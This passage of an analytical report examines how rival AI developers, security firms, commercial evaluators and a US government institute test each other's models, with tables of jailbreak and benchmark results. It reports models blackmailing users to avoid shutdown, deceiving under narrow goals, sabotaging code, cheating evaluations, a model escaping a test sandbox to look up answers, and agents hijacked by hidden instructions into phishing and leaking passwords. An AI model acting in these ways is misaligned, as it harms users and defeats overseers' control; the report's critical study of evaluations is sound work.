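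This is a fairly good defence, though parts of it are weaker than they look. Clark wanted the government to test foreign models from authoritarian countries, which would put more pressure on DeepSeek than on Anthropic. The finding of no materially new risk is also only partly against Anthropic's interest. It weakens the case for alarm, but customers also learn from it that DeepSeek is behind. Anthropic sells to intelligence agencies, so the most useful finding for it may be that a competitor is behind and poorly protected. Clark could also use either result to argue for export controls. He cited R1's strength as a sign that China was catching up, and the delay of DeepSeek's next model as evidence that the controls were working.

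The admission about Claude is more convincing, because a company inventing figures would have chosen ones that made it look better. Anthropic told Congress that its own models had answered half of a set of worrying questions about biological weapons, just after a congresswoman had praised them for refusing, and it gained nothing by saying so.

### DeepSeek's safety report

DeepSeek does not appear to have answered Amodei directly. ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek, and a Procurement IP Manifesto* collected Chinese commentary on the interview but included no reply from the company. The closest thing to a reply was the paper by Guo and colleagues on how DeepSeek built R1, which *Nature* published with a long safety report on 17 September 2025, a week after Clark submitted his answers. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark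 Paper*, the team added details about safety in response to peer reviewers' comments, so the reviewers probably influenced the disclosure more than Anthropic did.

Guo and colleagues concede that jailbreaks can get R1 to produce dangerous material, such as plans for making explosives, and that its reasoning ability can make such plans more workable. They also concede that anyone who retrains the public model can weaken its protections. They rate R1's overall built-in safety as "moderate" and comparable with that of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

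DeepSeek's researchers wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. A newer version of GPT-4o sorted the responses into unsafe answers, safe answers and refusals. The team then repeated the test with jailbreaks drawn from a collection of 2,232 templates.

| Model | Unsafe answers, plain questions | Refusals, plain questions | Unsafe answers, with jailbreaks |
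|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 17.1% | 30.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 26.2% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% | 12.1% |

R1 is comparable with GPT-4o on plain questions, but with jailbreaks it gave unsafe answers nearly three times as often as GPT-4o, a difference that the term "moderate" obscures. The comparison is slightly unfair to R1, because DeepSeek tested other companies' models with whatever filters those companies run. But most people who download R1 will run it without a filter, so 85.9% is the relevant figure for them. DeepSeek's simple filter uses a list of keywords to flag suspicious conversations, then uses the V3 model to determine whether to withdraw the answer.

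DeepSeek had no reason to exaggerate the weakness of its own model, so its figures are better evidence for Amodei's general point than anything Anthropic has published. However, they describe ordinary harms and do not single out biological weapons.

They also show a problem with Clark's method, which counted only refusals. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused fewer plain questions than R1 did, so a count of refusals would make R1 look more cautious. Yet R1 gave more than twice as many unsafe answers, because Claude usually responded with something harmless. In Clark's test, Claude 4 and R1-0528 may both have given careful, useless replies to some of the questions they answered. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the real gap in harmful help was larger or smaller than 20 to 12.

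DeepSeek's report does not answer the main question. None of its 28 kinds of harm is specifically about biological weapons, and it contains no test of whether R1 knows enough to help make one and no finding on whether R1 crosses a risk threshold. It also does not establish that DeepSeek tested R1 for safety before releasing it. DeepSeek must have run the comparison with Claude 3.7 Sonnet after R1's launch, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025. The report therefore does not resolve Clark's complaint that DeepSeek had not disclosed any testing before release.

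A researcher who published a critical review of the study, and described it in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, called the safety evaluation "very thorough" but objected that all of it was static. DeepSeek's jailbreak tests used fixed templates, whereas a real attacker changes tactics when one fails. However, DeepSeek did not appear to have done any safety testing before it released V3.2 that December, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*.

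### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

Anthropic tested DeepSeek's models without any arrangement for DeepSeek to test Claude in return. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their results on 27 August. Each company also relaxed some of its external filters so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

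In tests by OpenAI (2025), Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were the best of all the models at sticking to a developer's instructions when a user tried to talk them out of it. They were somewhat easier to jailbreak than OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. On tests of factual accuracy, they refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, which avoided many false statements but made them less useful.

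The jailbreak result shows how a rival's test can go wrong without any dishonesty. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways, for instance by translating it or asking how people did something "in the past." An automated grader scored the answers, and Claude came out slightly behind. OpenAI's researchers read through the errors and concluded that most of the gap came from the grader. The grader passed blunt refusals but often failed models that declined by changing the subject, which Claude did more often. In one case, a landlord wanted a polite way to turn away families with babies and people with disabilities. Sonnet 4 refused outright and passed, while Opus 4 listed lawful criteria for choosing tenants and failed.

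OpenAI would have looked better if it had published only the scores. Its correction is credible because it favoured a competitor. The correction also raises a question about Clark's figures, since outsiders do not know whether anyone at Anthropic looked for similar errors in the grading of R1-0528.

OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions had a different flaw, which helped Claude. It replayed, word for word, conversations in which human testers had misled particular OpenAI models. Those attacks exploited weaknesses in OpenAI's models and might not expose Claude's. OpenAI acknowledged that this made Claude's strong result unsurprising. A developer's tests fit its own models best and can make a competitor look worse or better than it is, depending on how the developer built the tests.

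Anthropic's half of the exercise also had mixed results. OpenAI's o3 behaved better than Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 in most respects, according to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an unofficial summary. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did worse than comparable Claude models, especially in their willingness to help with misuse. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) cites detailed instructions for making drugs as an example. Anthropic used Claude as a grader and warned that some of its set-ups might have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. Anthropic's praise for o3 is more persuasive than its criticism of the other models, because it ranked a competitor's model above its own flagship.

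The exchange comes close to the conditions under which Milgrom and Roberts expect competition to reveal the truth. The two companies wanted opposite conclusions, and each knew its own models well enough to challenge a false claim about them. But the arrangement could also make both sides lenient, since a company that publishes a harsh report can expect one back. The reports contain enough unflattering detail to suggest that any leniency was limited. Anthropic's findings were easier for OpenAI to accept than they appear, though, because OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 and could present many of the weaknesses as problems it was solving.

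The tests also did not cover everything a government would want to know. OpenAI wrote that it was looking for worrying tendencies, not estimating how likely they were to cause real-world harm. It warned against sweeping comparisons, partly because each company knew its own models better. Neither company published a finding from the exercise on whether the other's models had crossed a dangerous-capability threshold. The cooperation also depended on goodwill, and Techzine reported that Anthropic later revoked OpenAI's access to its models.

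A developer that publishes nothing about its models' dangers is unlikely to volunteer to exchange tests with a rival. Rivals can still test an open-weight model like R1 on their own, but they lose the reply from a developer that knows the model and has reason to correct mistakes.

### Criticism of xAI

Samuel Marks of Anthropic and Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working at OpenAI, both criticized xAI in July 2025 for releasing Grok 4 without a model card. Barak wrote on X that xAI's handling of safety was "completely irresponsible." He said he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor.

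The critics' main complaint was that there was no model card, which anyone could check, so their jobs had little bearing on whether they were right. But their jobs may have affected which companies they criticized and how strongly. Marks partly addressed this objection by admitting that OpenAI and Google had also published late.

Pointing out that a card is missing takes little effort and is easy to verify, but it doesn't show what the model can do. xAI published its card about a month later, and no public evidence shows whether the criticism sped up its release. The card gave outsiders test results to argue about.

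### Rival claims in 2026

More recent comparisons between companies have not always favored the company that published them. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, when told to pursue a narrow goal single-mindedly, seemed more willing to manipulate or deceive others than earlier models from Anthropic and its competitors. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), the company also found that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had knowingly given small amounts of help toward chemical weapons in some computer-use tests. Anthropic judged the overall risk low but not negligible.

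These admissions make Anthropic's statements about competitors somewhat easier to believe, since a company that hid its own bad results would deserve less trust about its rivals'. But Anthropic markets itself as the careful AI company, and candour is part of that image, so the admissions harm it less than they would harm most firms. They also complicate Clark's contrast between American models with guardrails and Chinese models without them.

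Developers and outsiders now run some tests together. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which leading models, acting autonomously, sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers. One of the five authors works at the UK AI Security Institute and two work at Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the lead author's work. The team's report from the previous year covered models from across the industry, including Anthropic's Claude, and found that models would sometimes blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. Including Anthropic's own models is a useful protection, because a test designed to embarrass competitors might also embarrass Anthropic. The government co-author brings another point of view, but a joint paper is still one set of tests and cannot provide an independent check of its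 own results.

xAI's comparison of hacking skills in its Grok 4.5 card is a rival claim too. It differs from Clark's in one helpful way. Because xAI added the footnote about Opus 4.8's refusals, a reader could discard the comparison without having to ask xAI for anything.

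## Tests by security companies and other commercial evaluators

A rival developer gains when a competitor's model looks dangerous, but a company that sells AI security gains when any popular model looks dangerous, because every business using that model may then want protection. Other commercial evaluators have a reason to be lenient, because they sell services to the developers whose models they rank.

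### How testers earn money

Cisco sells AI Defense, a product that tests AI models for weaknesses and filters their inputs and outputs. In 2024 Cisco bought Robust Intelligence, an AI security startup, for $400 million, according to CTech's *Robust Intelligence*. For a business like this, a published test of a famous model is cheap advertising, because it demonstrates the product's methods and reporters will spread an alarming result for free.

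A testing firm that publishes bad news about a customer risks losing that customer's business. It has no business to lose if the developer has never bought anything from it, and the developer of an open-weight model cannot cut off its access. If the model is well protected, the firm can drop the project, and readers will never know that the test took place.

Some firms face commercial pressure both to publicize a model's risks and to play them down. Gray Swan, founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, offers testing and protection to both AI developers and businesses that use AI, according to its page *Research-First AI Security*. It also sells developers scores that compare their models with those of their peers, according to *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*. A frightening public report on a leading model might help Gray Swan sell protection to businesses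 but annoy the model's developer.

### Cisco's test of DeepSeek R1

On 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, Singer, Karbasi and colleagues published a test of the model on Cisco's blog. The team came from Robust Intelligence and the University of Pennsylvania. They drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests that researchers use to compare models, and ran an automated jailbreaking program on each. The program got R1 to comply with all 50, an attack success rate of 100%.

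The post said that the method resembled the one in AI Defense and that the assessment cost less than $50. It advised businesses to use "third-party guardrails," a category that includes Cisco's product. Two days later, Fortune (2025) reported that R1 had "failed every single test." Gizmodo's *DeepSeek Gets an ‘F’ in Safety From Researchers* also led with the 100% failure rate.

The test measured only safeguards, so the 100% result does not show how much R1 could help a criminal. Singer and colleagues also did not say whether they tested R1 with DeepSeek's filter, which stopped most jailbreaks in DeepSeek's later tests.

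### The same result with the other models included

Cisco also tested other companies' models and charted the results. The only one its accompanying text named for contrast was OpenAI's o1, which had the lowest rate. SecurityWeek reported o1's rate as 26%. Capacity's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gave the figure for Claude, and TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* gave the figure for Llama, Meta's open-weight model. The counts in the table below were calculated from the percentages.

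| Model | Complied, out of 50 | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 50 | 100% | 93% to 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48 | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 86% | 74% to 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | 36% | 24% to 50% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 13 | 26% | 16% to 40% |

Cisco's post said that other leading models had shown "at least partial resistance," but Llama resisted only two of 50 requests. Cisco could have announced just as accurately that two of the best-known American models complied at least 86% of the time.

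Cisco's figures are detailed enough for a paired test, unlike Anthropic's figures for R1-0528. R1 complied with every request, so it differed from another model only on the requests that the other model resisted. Assuming that every model faced the same 50 requests, R1 and Llama differed on two, which could easily be chance (p = 0.5). R1 and GPT-4o differed on seven, which is probably not chance (p = 0.016). The gaps between R1 and the Claude and o1 models are far too large to be chance. Cisco's test is therefore very useful to a business choosing between R1 and o1, but almost useless for choosing between R1 and Llama.

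The comparison also weakens Cisco's explanation. Singer and colleagues suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms." But Llama 3.1 405B did about as badly, and Meta did not train it that way. A commenter on the post offered a simpler explanation, that DeepSeek had put little effort into safety. Cisco's data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

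None of this makes Cisco's 100% figure wrong. DeepSeek's own tests of unfiltered R1 and a US government test from that September both support Cisco's main finding. DeepSeek found a much wider gap between R1 and GPT-4o than Cisco did, perhaps partly because it tested GPT-4o with OpenAI's filters on. The strength of Cisco's attack may also have narrowed the gap in Cisco's results. A test that defeats nearly every model's safeguards hides the differences between models, and it suits a company that sells protection for all of them.

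### An attempt to replicate it

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, published what it described as a replication of Cisco's test. One researcher, who was not a computer scientist, talked to R1 in Korean about subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as Xi Jinping's rule and the treatment of Uyghurs. R1's first answers were guarded, but it later described Xi's conduct as dictatorial and gave a detailed account of repression in Xinjiang. The researcher concluded that Cisco's test was valid and that R1 was easier to jailbreak than other AI platforms.

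The experiment does not support that conclusion. It tested only R1, so it cannot rank R1 against other platforms. It also tested a different safeguard, since a model could discuss Xi freely and still refuse to help with a cyberattack. Many people would consider it good that R1 discussed Xinjiang openly. The dates do not fit a replication either, because the researcher ran the conversations on 25 and 27 January, several days before Cisco published its method.

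The experiment shows that R1's political censorship was easy to get around, at least in Korean. For people who cite it as independent confirmation of Cisco's figures, DeepSeek would be a better source.

### Naming one model and hiding the rest

A tester can also shape a comparison by deciding which models to name. NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings for online information, tested eleven chatbots on false news stories in January 2025. DeepSeek's chatbot failed 83% of the time and tied for second-to-last place, according to Gizmodo's *The Knives Are Coming Out for DeepSeek AI*. NewsGuard did not name the other ten, whose failure rates ran from 30% to 93%, so at least one unnamed competitor did worse than DeepSeek.

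The 83% figure also combines two kinds of failure. DeepSeek repeated false claims 30% of the time and gave no real answer 53% of the time. NewsGuard called the chatbot a mouthpiece for China, partly because it answered a question about an invented assassination in Syria with a diplomatic statement about non-interference. According to Gizmodo, nine of the other ten chatbots endorsed the invented story, which is arguably worse than not answering the question.

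NewsGuard's general manager replied that the report was about an industry-wide problem, and that earlier audits had named ChatGPT-4 and reported failure rates of 98% and 100% for it. That is a fair answer to a charge of always sparing American companies, but it doesn't explain why readers of this report could identify only the Chinese newcomer.

### CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek's code

CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, ran a far larger test than Cisco's. Its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) examined whether irrelevant political details made R1 write less secure software. Researchers gave it 50 programming tasks, added phrases about who the code was for, and ran each combination five times, for 30,250 prompts in all. An AI judge scored the code. In a sample of 85, its verdicts on whether code was vulnerable matched a human's 91%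 of the time.

R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no added phrase, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike announced that political triggers raised the likelihood of severe flaws "by up to 50%." In this example, the rate rose by 8.2 percentage points, a relative increase of 43%.

CrowdStrike's "up to" figure is also the highest of many results. It tested 121 combinations of phrases, each with 250 responses. If no phrase had any effect and the true rate were always 19%, luck alone would probably push the highest of about 120 results to around 25%. The Tibet figure is therefore less striking than it looks, though still somewhat higher than expected from luck. CrowdStrike called several of the effects statistically significant but did not mention correcting for the number of phrases tried. Two other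 findings are more persuasive. References to Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, all made the code worse, and chance would not explain why those subjects had that effect. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always agreed.

CrowdStrike compared R1 with two Western models but identified them only by size and type. Its page ends by inviting readers to try its security platform for free. Still, its researchers thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. They suggested that the insecure code was an accidental result of political training and said that other companies' models might have similar biases.

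Others who reported the study left out much of that caution. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, titled its brief *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025) and urged Congress to ban Chinese models from government devices. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* presented the maximum increase as a general rule. Uren's *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (2025) was unusual in discussing the study alongside an American model. A security company can benefit when others write bolder headlines than it would, without having to defend the exaggeration.

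### Frontier Security and Kimi K3

Yaron Singer and Paul Kassianik, two of the researchers behind Cisco's test, later moved to Frontier Security, an American startup that Singer founded. On 6 August 2026, the startup reported that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had escaped from a sealed test environment. The model was supposed to solve security exercises on its own, but it found that it could reach the internet and looked up the answers.

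Singer told Bloomberg that Kimi K3 lacked guardrails and that this made it "a very good hacking model," according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). That remark conflates safeguards with capability. UK AISI and CAISI had found in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the model's cyber capabilities were well behind those of the newest leading models.

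Frontier had built the test with Inspect, free software from UK AISI, and the settings allowed some internet connections. Ticong (2026) reports in *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* that the institute told WIRED Frontier's claims were "inaccurate and irresponsible" and that users have to configure the software themselves. The institute was defending its own product, so it was not neutral either. But Frontier agreed that there had been a leak and said only that it had not opened the connection on purpose.

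The British government's name made the story bigger. ChinaTechNews' *While American AI Models Race to Commit Felonies, China’s Kimi Broke Out* (2026) links to a post by Frontier whose web address contains the claim that Kimi K3 broke the institute's evaluations. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, then placed the tests in the UK. Some readers came to believe that a Chinese model had escaped from a British government laboratory, when the actual event was an American startup's faulty set-up.

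To show that Kimi K3 has less restraint than other models, Frontier would have to test them in the same leaky environment. The press reports mention no such comparison, and The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment* reports that Frontier itself expected other models to take the same shortcut. Two weeks earlier, UK AISI had reported cheating in all of its own evaluations of hacking ability. Frontier argues more convincingly, in The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026), that anyone can download Kimi K3, whereas the American models that had recently broken out of tests were unreleased or had their safeguards lowered for testing. This is a good reason to worry about open-weight models, including American ones.

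### Evaluators that sell to the developers they rank

Scale AI's conflict of interest is the opposite of Cisco's, because it sells developers training data and also ranks their models on its SEAL leaderboards. It keeps the test questions secret, which stops developers from training on them but also prevents outsiders from checking the results. Bansal and Maini point out in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* that Scale's customers have included OpenAI and Cohere, whose models it ranks, and that such an evaluator has an incentive to choose tests that show off its clients' strengths. They propose that evaluators publicly disclose their financial ties and separate the staff who sell data from those who run tests, as banks do with conflicting departments.

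They also argue that rankings can be biased even if everyone is honest. If the same experts write a client's training data and later judge its answers, they may prefer the client's model because it writes the way they do. To test this, Bansal and Maini used two AI models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to play the experts at two imaginary evaluation companies. Each wrote 10,000 answers, and the researchers trained a separate model on each set. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then each compared the two trained models' responses to about 800 questions.

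| Judge | Preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the model trained on Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

Each judge ranked its own student model first. Bansal and Maini calculate a "self-bias" of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude and suggest that the two may judge differently. But both percentages are the same gap of 93 verdicts divided by different totals, so they cannot show which judge is more biased. Claude's student may have been better, in which case most of the bias was GPT-4o's. Human experts might favour their own style more or less than AI models do. The experiment does show that the choice of judge can reverse a ranking without any cheating.

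In June 2025 Meta, which makes the Llama models, paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead AI work at Meta. The deal added a stronger conflict of interest to the one Bansal and Maini describe, because Meta now owns nearly half of a company that ranks Meta's models and those of its competitors. OpenAI wound down its work with Scale soon afterwards, which gave Scale less reason to favor OpenAI and probably made it more dependent on Meta. The stake is not evidence that Scale has changed any scores, but outsiders would find it hard to tell because the questions are secret.

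### The testers' defence

Security companies have a good answer to some of this criticism, partly because they publish quickly. Cisco published its findings within two weeks of R1's release, while DeepSeek took almost eight months to publish its own safety report. Businesses deciding whether to install R1 that February had little other information about its safety, and Cisco's warning was broadly right.

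Cisco has also criticized the kind of closed models that American companies sell. In *Proprietary Problems* (2026), Cisco researchers Conley and Chang reported that leading closed models' defences collapse under repeated attempts. They warned that a single attack success rate, like the one behind the R1 headlines, may not be enough to base safety decisions on. This is evidence against a bias towards American developers, but weaker evidence against a commercial bias, since a company that sells protection also benefits when closed models look vulnerable.

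The testers can also point out that they often use public questions, so a firm that invents or exaggerates results risks its reputation. HarmBench is public, R1 is free to download, and at $50 a run almost anyone could afford to check Cisco's work. But Singer and colleagues left the details of their jailbreaking program for a later post, so outsiders could repeat the questions but not the attack. One reader asked in the comments for a procedure others could use to reproduce the results.

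Developers can also train on public questions. Amin Karbasi, a co-author of the R1 test and now Cisco's chief AI scientist, said this may be why so many models score highly on security tests, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Cisco has since released its own security models and measured them with a benchmark it built internally. Because Cisco both developed and tested these models, its reputation is at risk only if it lets others run the benchmark.

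## US government evaluations of Chinese models

Government testers don't sell AI or protection against it, but they answer to politicians who may prefer one result to another. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and the department's job includes promoting American industry.

### CAISI's mandate

President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan directs CAISI to study Chinese frontier models and publish evaluations of them. According to NIST's press release for the first evaluation, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI is also to assess American and "adversary" AI systems, track the adoption of foreign AI, and look for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' models. NIST also calls CAISI a key part of its efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI."

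These instructions affect which models get a public report. Each report is about a Chinese model and uses American models as the standard of comparison. An American open-weight model might be just as easy to misuse, but the instruction to publish covers only Chinese models.

Four of CAISI's reports cover three DeepSeek models from 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking from Moonshot AI, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and GLM-5.2 from the Beijing company Z.ai. The tests differ a good deal from report to report.

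| Report | General performance | Dangerous capability | Safeguards | Biological weapons risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, September 2025 | Yes | Hacking | Jailbreaks and hijacking of agents | None among the announced findings |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Yes | Hacking | No | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Yes | Hacking | No | No |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Yes | Hacking | Hacking, biology and hijacking of agents | Safeguards only |

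CAISI's later test of Kimi K3, which it ran jointly with the British institute, covered only hacking, as UK AISI and CAISI explained.

CAISI does not say in any of the four reports whether a model crosses a danger threshold, because it compares Chinese models with American ones and not with a fixed level of danger. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), for example, reports that GLM-5.2 is about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's conclusions about Opus 4.6 would apply only partly to GLM-5.2, because Anthropic controls the safeguards around its own model, while anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can remove its safeguards.

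### The September 2025 study of DeepSeek

CAISI's first report, released on 30 September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI built others with universities and federal agencies.

On general ability, NIST announced that the best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost every test. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved "over 20% more tasks." That December CAISI published these scores, in percent, alongside those of Kimi K2 Thinking:

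| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Hacking | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench | Hacking | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU | Knowledge | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
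| GPQA | Science | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 | Maths | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Maths | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

"Over 20%" is a cautious description, since Opus 4 fixed 22% more of the software bugs in SWE-Bench Verified than DeepSeek's V3.1 did, and GPT-5 solved 84% more of the exercises in Cybench. On MMLU-Pro, however, the best American model was only about one point ahead. V3.1 also beat gpt-oss, the only open-weight model among the four American ones, on six of these eight tests. NIST's statement that DeepSeek's models "lag behind U.S. models" does not make this clear.

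When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's own jailbreak tests of the original R1 support the finding that its safeguards are weak. But *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the downloadable weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's service. DeepSeek's jailbreak filter was therefore not running. The 94% figure applies to people who download the model and is probably much too high for people who use DeepSeek's app.

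CAISI also tested the models as agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those running on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away their users' passwords.

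The underlying rates show that the problem was common, which the ratio of 12 alone could not establish. According to Ticong, R1 tried to send two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts in one set of tests, while the leading American model sent none.

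NIST also announced that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The ratio sounds more dramatic than the underlying rates. On one set of questions, V3.1 agreed with such claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

CAISI found that one American model was 35% cheaper on average than V3.1 at a similar level of performance across 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the American model as GPT-5 mini. In its heading for this finding, NIST wrote that DeepSeek's models cost more than "comparable U.S. models," although the comparison involved only one U.S. model.

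### What the Commerce Secretary added

NIST's announcement also quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who said the report was clear that "American AI dominates," and that DeepSeek's weakness showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted."

CAISI tested models from only one Chinese company, DeepSeek, so its findings do not support a judgment on foreign AI in general. It wrote that the spread of DeepSeek's models "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security. According to Daily Security Review, CAISI's researchers also cautioned that the findings were preliminary and limited to the areas they had tested.

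Lutnick's remark also groups together problems that affect different people. Users are disappointed if a model is bad at maths, while a model that is easy to jailbreak mainly endangers the people its users want to harm. The hijacking result best supports his advice against relying on DeepSeek, because a model that is easy to hijack endangers the users themselves.

The quotation from the head of CAISI's department shows what he wanted readers to conclude, and many of them will have seen it before any of the numbers. None of this shows that CAISI's staff distorted their results.

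### Hartford's criticism

Eric Hartford, a developer who makes AI models without safeguards, called the study a "political hit piece." He objects in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that CAISI found no backdoors or spyware, ignored other open models, used secret tests and gave no method for its cost figures. Hartford has an interest in the matter, because his models would also do badly on a test of refusals. His objections still deserve checking one by one, as they vary in quality.

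He is right that CAISI produced no evidence of a backdoor, but NIST had not announced one. He invites readers to run DeepSeek's weights on their own machines and confirm that no data leaves them. That experiment would not test for hijacking. A model that sends no data on its own can still email a password to a stranger if it has access to an email account and reads a message telling it to.

Hartford also accuses NIST of blurring the difference between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and running the model locally, which does not. The distinction matters for privacy, but it matters less for CAISI's measurements, which describe local use best because CAISI tested the weights. His complaint applies much more to Lutnick's remark about foreign AI than to the tests.

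One of the four American models CAISI compared with DeepSeek, gpt-oss, is open, so the claim that CAISI included no other open models is wrong. Hartford calls gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak" but gives no figures. He has a better point about the models CAISI left out, such as Meta's Llama and those of the French company Mistral. Llama had done about as badly as R1 in Cisco's test. Including it might have shown that weak safeguards are common among open models, as Hartford believes, which would have made the contrast between China and America less sharp.

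His objection to secret tests is partly right. Outsiders cannot check CAISI's private benchmarks, but Cybench, SWE-Bench Verified and GPQA are public. According to Ticong, the jailbreaks were public too. Anyone with enough computing power can therefore repeat much of CAISI's work on DeepSeek's models.

He is mistaken about cost. He wrote that DeepSeek's models "allegedly cost more per token" and that CAISI provided no methodology. CAISI had measured the cost of completing whole tasks, including retries and tool use, which can be high even when each token (the small unit of text by which developers charge) is cheap. Daily Security Review reports that CAISI explained why it chose a smaller American model for the comparison and acknowledged the limits of that choice.

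Hartford also complains that CAISI looked for Chinese political bias but not American bias. This fairly describes the announced results, and it follows from CAISI's instructions, which mention only foreign influence. CAISI's results therefore do not show which model gives the most balanced account of world politics.

### How CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released V4 Pro, a much larger open-weight model, in April 2026. CAISI (2026) published an evaluation on 1 May and concluded that V4 was the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the American frontier. It reported these scores:

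| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench | Software | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | No score | 46% |
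| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Maths | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Maths | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Maths | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
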